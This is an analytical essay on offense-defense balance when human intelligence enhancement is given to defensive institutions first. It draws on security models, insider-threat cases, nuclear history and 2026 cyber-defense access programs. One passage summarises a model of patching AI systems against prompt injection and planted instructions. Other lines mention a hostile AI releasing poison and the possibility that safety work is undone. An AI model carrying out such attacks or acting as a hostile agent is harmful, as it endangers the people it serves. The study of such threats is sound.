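Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern of attackers gaining first and defenders later:

- Full protection at any one point makes an attack there almost useless.
- With enough investment, a defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can probably exploit at least one point that the defender covers poorly.
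- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something significant if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defense appears to break the second condition. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, and every surviving missile hits the ship. On average, two missiles hit when there are 10 missiles and 10 interceptors, and 200 hit when there are 1,000 of each. The expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D ÷ A), where A is the number of missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor works and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits. If both sides grow equally, D ÷ A stays the same and the number of hits rises in proportion to A. To limit hits to about two against 1,000 missiles, the ship would need four interceptors per missile.

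A ship could in theory launch enough interceptors to block every missile, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that missile defense probably favors the attacker more and more as both sides' forces grow. Defensive drones might do better against a drone swarm, since they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, but it is far from certain that a defender could field enough of them to stop every attacker.

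Garfinkel and Dafoe leave terrorism and attacks with pathogens to later work, but their conditions can apply to both. Catching plotters one by one resembles missile defense, and no amount of spending can cover every possible plot. If the police stop 99 percent of plots, a hundredfold rise in plots means a hundredfold rise in successful attacks, so the police have to become more reliable to keep successful attacks from increasing.

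For pathogens, whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the defense. Defenders who make one vaccine per virus would have to cover every virus that someone could design, which no one can do. Cleaning the air protects against any airborne disease, and it is needed only where people breathe one another's air. There are many such places, but the number is finite, and defenders could in principle equip enough of them to stop an outbreak from growing. Smarter attackers can design new viruses far more easily than they can add to the number of buildings, which is another reason to prefer attack-independent defenses.

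### Attack surfaces that keep growing

In the model of 100 flaws, each side searches once. Real defenders go on searching and repairing, so perhaps all they need is time. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out when this is true for AI systems. Such systems have ordinary software flaws, but an attacker can also trick the model with a cleverly worded prompt or with instructions planted in a document that it reads. In each round, testers discover some of the attacks that still work, and engineers repair the system. The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

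- In every round, the testers have at least a chance e of finding any particular attack that still works.
- Each attack they find stops working by the next round.
- Later changes to the system never undo an earlier repair.

Suppose the number of possible attacks is fixed at N. After t rounds, the chance that at least one still works is at most N(1 − e)^t. Each attack has at most a 1 − e chance of surviving one round, so it has at most a (1 − e)^t chance of surviving t rounds. The chance that at least one attack survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

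With 1,000 possible attacks and an e of 5 percent, it takes 225 rounds to bring the chance below 1 percent. With a million possible attacks, it would take only 360. Raising e to 10 percent cuts the time for 1,000 attacks to 110 rounds. So making the tester more perceptive can help more than greatly shortening the list of attacks.

However, e depends on the attack that testers are least likely to find. If they have no chance of finding one attack, e is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, however well they handle the rest. This is a good argument for enhancing defenders, who might then find flaws that nobody can see today. But if attackers are also enhanced, one of them might see something that every defender overlooks.

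The result also weakens if the attack surface keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan consider an AI system that accepts longer and longer conversations, which make new attacks possible. Defenders can still close each attack eventually, but at every moment some other attack may be open. For example, if a new attack becomes possible every Monday and engineers always close it by the following Monday, a patient attacker, who needs only one working attack, always has one available, even though none lasts longer than a week.

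Defenders can do much better if one repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose 1,000 attacks fall into ten families of 100, and each round of testing tries one attack at random. If each repair stops only the attack that was tried, stopping all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If each repair stops the whole family, it takes about 29. The difference is large because most of the 7,500 rounds go to finding the last few attacks that still work.

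A computer has checked the theorem's proof, but the theorem's assumptions are much harder to meet outside software. Engineers can often repair a program within days of finding a flaw, whereas HIV still has no vaccine. Physical protections also decay as filters clog and governments cut budgets. Majumdar and Chavan point out that even in AI systems, further training can undo earlier safety work. They add that defenders learn about some attacks only after a real incident has caused harm. That may be tolerable for a company whose chatbot misbehaves, but the first engineered pandemic could be the catastrophe that defenders needed to prevent. For biological attacks, the theorem is therefore more useful as a list of what defenders must achieve than as a reason to expect that they will achieve it.

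In a separate model, Majumdar and Chavan treat the search for a single flaw as a race between attacker and defender. If the attacker discovers flaws at rate x and the defender at rate m, the attacker finds the flaw first with probability x ÷ (x + m). Multiplying both rates by the same factor leaves this probability unchanged, so in this model enhancing both searches equally helps neither side. The defender can still gain by repairing faster after a break-in, because the harm lasts only until the repair. Faster repair can also discourage attackers by making a successful break-in less valuable to them. This might deter a thief, but it is unlikely to deter someone who wants to end civilization and needs only a brief opening.

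*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a defender whose effort is spread more thinly as the number of systems to protect grows. If nothing learned on one system helps to detect attacks on another, protection at each system falls toward zero as systems are added, but if every lesson carries over fully, the number of systems doesn't matter. A hospital that recognizes a new attack can warn every other hospital, so a large population of defenders has an advantage if its members share what they know. Bono argues that they will probably share too little, because each organization bears the burden of sharing while others get much of the benefit. Sharing also can't help against an attack that strikes everywhere at once.

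### Ideas and legwork

So far, this section has assumed that equal enhancement makes attackers and defenders equally better at finding flaws. But the same gain in IQ might speed up an attacker's work much more than a defender's. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises this worry about AI researchers and their regulators. Enhancement should most help work limited by difficult ideas, such as fundamental research. Regulation is slowed more by legwork, because someone has to explain the danger to officials, who need time to absorb it, negotiate with one another and deal with lobbyists and other crises. If researchers speed up more than regulators, regulators may become unable to restrain them. Benson-Tilsen calls this "regulatory escape" and says similar things happen with tax evasion and pirated media.

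Escape could also occur if officials, who are used to ordinary people, don't understand what much smarter people are doing or don't notice when they are lying or overconfident. Disputes over enhancement could also distract governments or set them against one another, leaving less attention for dangerous research. The essay collects every plausible argument that enhancement would raise the risk from AI, including some that Benson-Tilsen doesn't accept, so it is better evidence that the problem is conceivable than that it is likely.

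A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an attack takes eight months of thinking and two of practical work, while the defense against it takes two months of thinking and eight of construction. If enhancement makes everyone think five times as fast, the attack takes 3.6 months and the defense 8.4, so the defense arrives nearly five months after the attack instead of at the same time. Enhancement favors the defender if the defense is the side that needs more thinking. For example, proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind is nearly all thinking, so enhancement would speed it up far more than it would speed up a terrorist's effort to build a nuclear bomb, which is held up mainly by the lack of plutonium.

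Benson-Tilsen's main reply, in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anybody with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Making nuclear material melt down is easier than getting useful energy from it. Most changes to a complicated thing make it worse, so people who want to improve it have to find one of the few that don't. If that is right, a general increase in ideas should help those who want to do good more than those who want to do harm.

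The essay adds that many good projects allow only one attempt. A country cannot try out twenty governments and keep the best, so its people have to reason carefully in advance. Someone who only wants to cause damage can usually fail and try again. Extra intelligence should therefore be worth more to people who cannot learn by trial and error.

The surgeon example is convincing for harm that is already easy to do. Enhancement adds little to the danger from knives, because nobody needs a higher IQ to use one. But defense-first sequencing is mostly about attacks that hardly anyone can carry out today, and some of these are hard because attackers lack a necessary idea. An attack that requires designing a new pathogen is also like surgery in that few of the possible ways to do it would work. For attacks like these, the greater difficulty of doing good doesn't show that defenders would gain more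 from enhancement.

If defenders have to succeed the first time and attackers can keep trying, attackers start with an advantage, and enhanced foresight may only reduce it. But by the same argument, smarter defenders would be most valuable for anticipating attacks that have never happened. A good idea of that kind can also save practical work. For example, a vaccine that protected against a whole family of viruses would spare doctors many separate trials and vaccination campaigns.

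### What faster coding did to finished software

Nobody has yet observed a society where everyone became much smarter, but AI has recently made one kind of mental work much faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers who adopted AI coding tools. They compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had access to them. They applied the same method to a paid subscription with no AI features and found no lasting effect, which suggests that the gains did not come merely from developers signing up during busy periods.

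The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, AI agents that write code under supervision, and AI agents that complete whole tasks by themselves. Together they raised the number of "commits", the bundles of changes that developers save, by 180 percent, and developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30 percent.

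Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the later stages, where people still had to review the code, fit it together and decide when it was ready. They estimate that new code is a very poor substitute for this human effort. In their model, if 1 percent more code initially raises output at the next stage by about half a percent, and human effort there stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code raises that output by only about 26 percent. Writing code faster would therefore soon add little output unless review sped up too.

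Their figures for apps are more discouraging. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find and adopt them, and the data don't show which.

All of this fits the fear that defenders will have plenty of ideas and few finished defenses. An AI might design hundreds of vaccines in the time it takes doctors to test one. During the waiting period that defense-first sequencing proposes, the AI, much like these coding tools, would work very quickly and hand its results to unenhanced people. This strengthens the case for giving the AI more of the later work, or for enhancing the people who review and approve defenses.

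The study is weaker evidence about a world in which everyone is enhanced. The coding tools sped up the writers more than the reviewers, but human enhancement would make the reviewers smarter too. They could check designs faster and might spot problems that reviewers miss today. The remaining delays would come from work that doesn't depend on thinking, such as waiting for trial participants to encounter a virus or for factories to deliver equipment. Even in software, the bottleneck may not last. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers expect better AI to relieve it. The 30 percent figure also leaves out any effect that agents working alone have on releases, because they cannot release software themselves.

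Attackers also face later stages. They must obtain materials, build a weapon and deliver it undetected, and having more ideas would not remove those obstacles. But some of the steps that slow defenders down do not apply to attackers. Bono notes that defenders have to turn each flaw they discover into a safe change that keeps their systems running and compatible with everything else. Someone trying to crash a power grid does not have to keep it working. A vaccine likewise has to be safe for millions of healthy people, a requirement that weapon makers do not face.

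Which side gains more therefore probably depends on the threat. Enhancement looks most dangerous where attackers lack ideas and defenders lack construction workers or trial data, as with a new engineered virus when buildings don't have good air filters. Once those filters are installed, much of the slow defensive work is done.

### Has the balance ever changed?

If attack and defense have always kept pace, they may continue to do so when people are smarter. Maxwell Tabarrok argues along these lines in his essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. Weapons have improved enormously over the centuries, but the share of people who die in wars shows no clear long-run trend. Each new weapon seems to have prompted a defense, or at least changed people's behavior enough to limit the damage.

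*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to the essay, objects that war deaths do not measure the balance. An advantage for defense can make wars longer and therefore deadlier, as in the First World War. Territory might be a better measure, since a lasting advantage for offense should let strong states take over weak ones. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, whereas 100,000 years ago the four most powerful groups surely controlled less than 1 percent. But territory is an imperfect measure too, because larger territories could also result from better roads, writing and government.

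Another point in the reply is that a brief advantage can be enough. Enemies with better weapons have conquered or wiped out many societies, and those societies did not benefit when other people later learned to resist the weapons. For a catastrophe from which civilization could not recover, the average balance between attack and defense over several centuries matters much less than whether there is a dangerous period and whether people get through it.

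The balance between offense and defense has sometimes shifted greatly. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the common view that machine guns and barbed wire moved the balance in Europe sharply toward defense before 1914, and that European governments didn't recognize this until they were fighting. If governments could misjudge weapons they already owned, an AI should be cautious about predicting the balance between two sides that have both just become much smarter.

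The deadliest wars have also grown deadlier, according to the reply to Tabarrok. Before 1600, no conflict had killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several have since. One commenter suggests that wars may instead have come to involve more countries at once, without becoming more destructive for those countries. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5 percent of the population where it was fought, but it barely affected the worldwide death rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet. Tabarrok's respondent called this a good point, and it makes the apparent trend much weaker evidence that war has become more destructive.

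Almost all of this evidence concerns states, which have a strong reason to develop defenses against their own weapons because rivals usually copy those weapons. Tabarrok gives this as one explanation for the long-run stability. According to the reply, it probably would not apply to a hostile AI, which might release a poison that harms only living things. It also fits the apocalyptic residual poorly, because an attacker who does not expect to survive has no need to invent a defense. Other people would have to develop one without the attacker's help and possibly without knowing what the weapon is.

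## How long defensive institutions keep the advantage of being enhanced first

Enhancing defensive institutions first would give their staff an edge over attackers until the attackers catch up. It would also give them time to build protections that can keep working afterwards.

### What a head start changes

The model of 100 software flaws shows how much each of these matters. Suppose enhancement raises a side's chance of finding any given flaw from 0.1 to 0.9.

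| Who is enhanced | Defenders' chance | Attackers' chance | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Defenders only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Defenders fully, attackers halfway | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Everybody | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Both sides halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Attackers only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 81 |

During the head start, attackers have one usable flaw instead of nine. The number climbs back to nine at most as they catch up, whereas if both sides had improved together, it would have risen to 25 before falling back to nine. Assuming steady improvement, attackers would have had about 20 usable flaws on average during the transition, compared with five if the defenders were already enhanced. The head start therefore removes most of the danger of the transition. It makes no difference afterward, when attackers have nine usable flaws in either case.

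Defenders do better if they keep searching and their repairs are permanent. Suppose they start with 100 flaws and each year find and fix nine-tenths of those that remain. On average, 10 flaws are left after one year, 1 after two and 0.1 after three. If fully enhanced attackers can also find nine-tenths of the flaws that are left, they would have an average of 9, 0.9 or 0.09 flaws to use after a head start of one, two or three years. This assumes that defenders can find every flaw, since one they could never see would survive a head start of any length.

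New flaws make the outcome worse. If ten appear every year, the number of unrepaired flaws settles at about 11 just before each yearly search and 1 just after it. It gets there within about three years, after which a longer head start doesn't reduce it and the public would gain very little by waiting. If enhanced engineers built new systems so quickly that 100 flaws appeared every year, the number would settle at 111 before each search and 11 after. Physical protection has less of this problem, because a city adds only a few buildings in a year.

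### Leaders, followers and ceilings

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early account of how such leads behave among AI companies. It starts from the falling cost of training AI models. Training a program to classify pictures from a standard collection with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Cheaper training lets more people afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the "access effect". It also has a "performance effect": the same money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new abilities first.

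A fall from $1,000 to $5 in four years means the price halved about every six months. At that rate, someone with a hundredth of the leader's budget could match the leader's result about three and a half years later. By then the leader has normally moved on to something better. The lead disappears if there is nothing better to move on to, a situation Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and no leader has been able to improve on that meaningfully since.

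Enhancement could also have a ceiling. If the AI's strongest treatment adds 40 IQ points, the institutions lose their edge when the public receives it. If the AI keeps finding stronger treatments and always gives them to the institutions first, the institutions can keep their edge. In a system with 100 flaws, if attackers have a 0.9 chance of finding each one, defenders with a 0.99 chance would leave about one usable flaw, compared with nine if they also had a 0.9 chance. This would improve safety, but the public would have to accept being a step behind indefinitely.

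Defenders can also keep an advantage in numbers after they lose their advantage in ability. Pilz and colleagues point out that a company whose models have reached a performance ceiling can still run far more copies of them than a small group can. Similarly, an agency can employ many more people than a terrorist cell. If two teams each have an independent 90 percent chance of finding a given flaw, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of them finds it. The second team adds less if its members think like the first team's, as they might after the same treatment and training.

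The AI could give defenders a lasting advantage by remaining more capable than any enhanced person and continuing to help them. Pilz and colleagues suggest a similar use for leading companies' models, which could find weaknesses in software before people with inferior models exploit them. They doubt that this would work in every field. Even an excellent model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker model. If people can't confirm that the AI is aligned, they may not want their safety to depend on its help forever.

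The comparison with AI companies is imperfect because training costs fall gradually, whereas one leaked drug recipe could close the gap in months. Pilz and colleagues do consider sudden losses of a lead. They call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people a "critical period", and want governments to use it to make society more resilient. They also warn developers against shortening it by publishing a model's parameters, the numbers needed to run it, because publication is irreversible.

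### How leads end

The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. George Mason University Libraries' *Ever Present Fear of Atomic Attack and Atomic Energy* describes that bomb as similar in design and power to the one dropped on Nagasaki. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 it might be six years before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and that the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five in 1946. American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet bomb to take about twice as long as it did.

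Spies inside the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, but Bostrom, drawing on the historian David Holloway, writes that Soviet scientists would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Perfect secrecy would thus have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. This suggests that an AI planning enhancement should give at least as much weight to rival programs as to leaks, especially once the first enhanced officials have shown that enhancement is possible.

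The Soviet government did not announce its test. Burr (2009) documents how the US Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and government scientists worked together to detect it. President Truman announced it to the public on September 23. A nuclear explosion scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. A foreign program that enhanced a few hundred people would leave much less evidence, so an agency might keep relying on its advantage for years after losing it.

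The United States' four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons gave it almost nothing beyond a lead over other countries, and it ended the period with no protection against a nuclear attack. Many of the scientists who built the bomb wanted international control of atomic energy, but Bostrom writes that their views carried little weight. Restrictions on the spread of nuclear weapons have lasted longer than the monopoly did. Only nine countries have the weapons today, partly because of treaties and other efforts against proliferation. A drug that made people smarter might be harder to restrict because, unlike a bomb, it might not need any scarce ingredient.

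Most technological leads end less dramatically. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* uses the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power. Every developed country now has it. If enhancement spreads in the same way, the agencies would still lose their edge, but perhaps without a crisis.

Leaks can end a lead sooner. Pilz and colleagues found that leading AI developers had become reluctant to publish their methods, so advances spread mainly through employees who changed companies. They also expect competitors, governments and major terrorist groups to try to steal models. An employee who quits an enhanced agency would take away the ability itself, not just knowledge of how it works.

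A secret known to enough people is likely to leak, even if each of them is very reliable. Suppose everyone on an agency's staff knows the method and has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of giving it away. With 10,000 staff, the agency should expect about one leak a year. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret for ten years, it would have to reduce each person's yearly chance to about one in a million. With only 100 staff, about 1 in 10,000 would be enough, but 100 people can't build nearly as much.

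The agency can expect the same amount of enhanced work before its first leak whether its staff is large or small. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year, the agency gets 10,000 person-years of work on average before the first leak, whether from 10,000 people in one year or 500 people in twenty. Rival programs keep advancing over that time, however many people the agency employs. This favors enhancing many defenders for a short time, which also shortens the public's wait. The exception is work that extra people can't speed up, such as waiting to see whether a vaccine prevents disease.

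The AI could lower the risk of leaks by giving the staff the treatment without explaining it. Someone could still smuggle out a pill or sell a blood sample. Whether an outsider could copy the treatment from either one would depend on the kind of treatment.

### Only some methods can enhance serving staff

Enhancing defensive institutions first requires a method that works on adults, because embryo selection and germline engineering cannot enhance the people already running a public health agency. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, most or all people already alive will probably gain little from enhancement, including the officials who would have to regulate dangerous research.

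An agency that relied on engineered embryos would wait some twenty years for its first enhanced recruits and perhaps twenty more before they held senior posts. They also might not want the job. The essay warns about parents and subcultures that enlist enhanced children in their own causes, and about regimes that coerce people into enhancement and then into particular kinds of work. A government that produced children to staff its defenses would be an obvious example.

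Starting with embryos would delay the head start but not necessarily shorten it. If a rival began four years later, its first enhanced children would still be four years younger. The delay might make the head start unnecessary, because the AI and unenhanced people would have two decades to install filters and store grain before any enhanced attacker grew up.

The proposal therefore makes sense only with something like a drug, a brain implant or gene editing for adults, none of which can yet produce a strong gain. These would differ in how long they kept the institutions ahead. A chemist can analyze a stolen pill, but a stolen implant is of little use without a surgical team. Some treatments would also let the supplier withdraw the enhancement later. Pilz and colleagues draw this distinction for AI models, since a company can cut off customers who use its model over the internet but not people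 who have downloaded its published parameters. Similarly, if a drug wore off within days, the agency could stop supplying anyone who resigned or came under suspicion, but it could not take back edited genes.

But an employer who can take away 40 IQ points has frightening power over its staff. Employees might keep quiet about misconduct for fear of losing their enhancement, and anyone planning to leave would have a strong reason to steal a supply first.

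### Attacks from inside

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores went to two US senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases, had acted alone in sending the letters. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than twenty years. According to the department, the vaccine program was failing and Ivins feared it would close, but it suddenly revived after the attacks. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the evidence.

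The scientific evidence was weaker than investigators had suggested. They matched mutations in the letter spores to a flask that Ivins kept. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported that the match was consistent with the FBI's account, but that the FBI had not ruled out other sources. For example, the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments on this possibility in 2007, but nobody carried them out. Congress's auditors, the GAO, also criticized the FBI in *Anthrax* (2014) for not measuring the uncertainty in its results.

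The committee made no finding on whether Ivins or anyone else was guilty, and the auditors took no position on the FBI's conclusion. The committee's chair said the scientific evidence was consistent with that conclusion "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The FBI replied that the investigation as a whole, and not science alone, had decided the case, according to a statement quoted in Fox News' *Panel finds no conclusive evidence to identify source of 2001 anthrax attacks*. The other evidence included Ivins's unexplained late nights alone in the laboratory just before each mailing.

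If the Department of Justice was right about Ivins, one of the people best able to protect the country against anthrax used it in an attack, and a defensive program gained from the resulting fear. Enhanced agencies would have the same incentive, because their budgets and privileges would depend on the threat. Even if the department was wrong, the case shows how hard it is to identify an attacker with specialist skills. Investigators worked more than 600,000 hours over seven years and for a time suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom they later cleared.

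The institute screened its staff poorly. A panel of outside experts reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records on a federal judge's order and concluded that his history should have kept him from getting a security clearance or handling dangerous pathogens (summarized in Reynolds 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). Good Morning America reported the panel's finding that this information was readily available to anyone who had pursued it. According to CBS News, the Army did not require periodic reinvestigation of laboratory workers until 2009, and it withdrew Ivins's access to the strain used in the attacks only after the FBI searched his house in November 2007.

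Such failures are common in organizations that guard dangerous things. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Background checks miss people who turn to crime years after they are hired, and even honest employees may give in if someone threatens their families. Organizations also often fail to act on warning signs. In one study of insiders who had sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had already worried their colleagues or supervisors, and their organizations had ignored the signs.

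Bunn and Sagan think organizations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite are especially likely to assume that none of them are traitors. In 1984, when Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was receiving death threats, her security service prepared for an attack from outside, but two of her own bodyguards killed her. An agency whose staff were chosen and enhanced by an AI would be more elite than any of these organizations, and its managers might find treachery even harder to imagine.

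Enhanced insiders would also understand the security around them better. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence official who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's records for his name to see whether anyone suspected him. His colleagues failed to catch him for many years. Unenhanced colleagues would do worse against a spy much cleverer than themselves, though enhanced colleagues might do better.

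Insiders are far more likely to do serious damage out of resentment, blackmail or fear for their careers than out of a wish to end civilization. If one employee in 10,000 would do such damage at some point, a staff of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. Three independent safeguards that each stopped 90 percent of attempts would let through one attempt in 1,000. But an insider who knew all three would wait until they were likely to fail together, so the real protection would be weaker.

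### Research that produces weapons

Loyal defenders can create danger too, because they have to discover attacks to prevent them. Until they finish their repairs, their notes list attacks that still work. In the model of 100 flaws, enhanced defenders would find 90. If a thief copied the list when they had repaired half of these, attackers would gain 45 usable flaws, almost twice as many as they would have at the worst moment if both sides improved together.

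Something like this happened in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, other people had used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it.

In biology, the equivalent of the list may be physical, because researchers who want to test a vaccine against a virus that doesn't yet exist may have to make the virus. Enhancement would let them foresee more such viruses, which would increase both the value of their work and the harm if a virus escaped. An agency can avoid much of this risk by choosing attack-independent defenses. Engineers who install far-UVC lamps, for example, don't need a catalog of new pathogens, and someone who stole their plans would learn little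 beyond which buildings still lack lamps.

### A minority that keeps its advantage

Even perfectly loyal staff might not want their head start to end. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that the first large group of enhanced people might be especially good at persuading society to let them do something dangerous, such as research on powerful AI. Enhanced staff might also use that skill to argue for a longer head start. They would be the leading experts on whether the defenses were ready, and they would lose their privilege by saying yes. They could argue for more time honestly, because someone who looks hard enough can always find another gap in the defenses.

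Enhanced officials could also keep their influence after losing their edge in ability. Pilz and colleagues describe companies that stay dominant after rivals have matched their products, because customers find it inconvenient to switch or because early profits paid for cheaper production. Similarly, after ten years as the cleverest people in government, enhanced officials might hold the senior posts and control the budgets. The public could then find it hard to replace them, even after catching up in IQ.

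People outside these institutions might react badly long before that. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that people who don't benefit from enhancement could stop believing they have any say in their future, and that enhanced people who are persecuted could become antisocial or reckless. It also says that if one country kept enhancement to itself, others might pursue powerful AI more urgently to avoid being overtaken. A government that thought the lead would be decisive might try to steal the method or even attack.

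How serious this is depends on the size of the gain. If 10,000 officials with an average IQ of 115 each gained 40 points, they would average 155. Assuming the standard bell curve holds worldwide, nearly a million people already score at least that high, and they do not control the world. Other people could still follow what the officials were doing and object to it. If the officials instead started at an average of 130 and gained 50 points, they would average 180, a score that only about 400 people would reach naturally, so few outsiders could check their reasoning.

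In the thought experiment, the AI also controls the enhancement method. A company that invented enhancement could refuse to share it, but enhanced officials could stop an aligned AI from offering it to the public after their head start only by turning the government against the AI or getting control of it themselves. That makes a lasting elite less likely than if people had invented enhancement on their own.

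### Guarding the guardians

The usual safeguard is to choose staff carefully and keep monitoring them. Bostrom notes that even if screening helps for only a few years, it can provide time to put more lasting countermeasures in place. Bunn and Sagan want the strictest reviews for the people who know most about how an organization protects itself. They also recommend treating employees well, which costs little money. In the study of computer sabotage, 92 percent of cases followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute.

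Agencies can also require two people to approve anything dangerous. This stops a lone insider, but in one database about a tenth of insider crimes involved several insiders. Bunn and Sagan therefore advise building several layers of security and employing inventive people to look for ways around them. Enhanced staff would be good at finding these weaknesses, but their written findings would be another target for theft.

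Outsiders need to watch the agency as a whole. For AI, Pilz and colleagues want governments to make leading companies share information about dangerous abilities, and want trusted researchers to examine the companies' models under controlled conditions. But inspectors of ordinary intelligence might not understand what an enhanced agency showed them. The natural solution is to enhance some inspectors, judges and legislators at the same time, preferably in institutions that compete with the agency for money and prestige.

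This oversight reduces how much the agency can build before the first expected leak, by a fifth if a fifth of the enhanced people are inspectors. Including officials from rival countries would give those countries less reason to start their own programs, but also more opportunities to copy the method. Enhanced inspectors have the same interest as the agency in prolonging their advantage, so it would be unwise to let either decide when the public can be enhanced.

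## What happened when cyber defenders got stronger AI first

In 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected cyber defenders models that could find and exploit software flaws, while withholding those abilities from the general public. Like general reasoning, this skill helps both attackers and defenders, because knowing about a flaw can help someone repair it or break in. Nobody has enhanced the staff of a defensive institution, so these programs are the nearest thing to a real test of institutions-first enhancement, although they gave defenders a tool rather than enhancing their cognition.

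### Who counts as a defender

Differential access is the general policy of giving defenders a capability earlier, or in stronger form, than everyone else. Its supporters think that withholding a dangerous model from everyone can backfire. Attackers may steal it, build their own, or download a free one that is only slightly worse, and defenders would then have nothing better to use against them.

The more dangerous a capability is, the more tightly a developer should control access to it. The developer can give away weak capabilities and encourage people to adopt them. For riskier ones, it can verify users' identities and limit what each user may do. It should deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, but make exceptions for a few defenders.

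To choose those defenders, the developer has to consider how many people depend on an organization and whether it can use the model competently and securely. A company whose software runs in millions of offices is a strong candidate, because each repair protects all its customers. A small water utility is vital to its town but may employ nobody who could act on the model's findings. An independent researcher runs no vital system but may find flaws in programs that thousands of organizations use.

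These defenders need different schemes. A developer could give early access to its models, and money, to firms that make security products for power and water systems, so that small utilities benefit when they buy those products. It could let many vetted researchers write working attacks on open-source software and watch what they do. It could gather a few highly capable organizations to repair widely used programs quickly. With the most dangerous models, the developer or a government could keep sole access and run simulated attacks on other organizations' systems on their behalf. Each scheme requires the developer to verify identities, monitor use and adjust the model's safeguards to the user.

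### Vetted users and restricted models

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program began as a pilot in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that individuals could prove their identity on a website, but GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted companies and researchers. With its next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI continued to restrict requests that could enable real-world harm, even from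 verified defenders.

Anthropic first gave access to a much smaller group. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

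In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, on June 9, the company released one new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and sent them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the safeguards on hacking, and only Glasswing partners could use it at first. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions were never switched to the weaker model, so most users got nearly everything the restricted model could do. The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, use the same arrangement.

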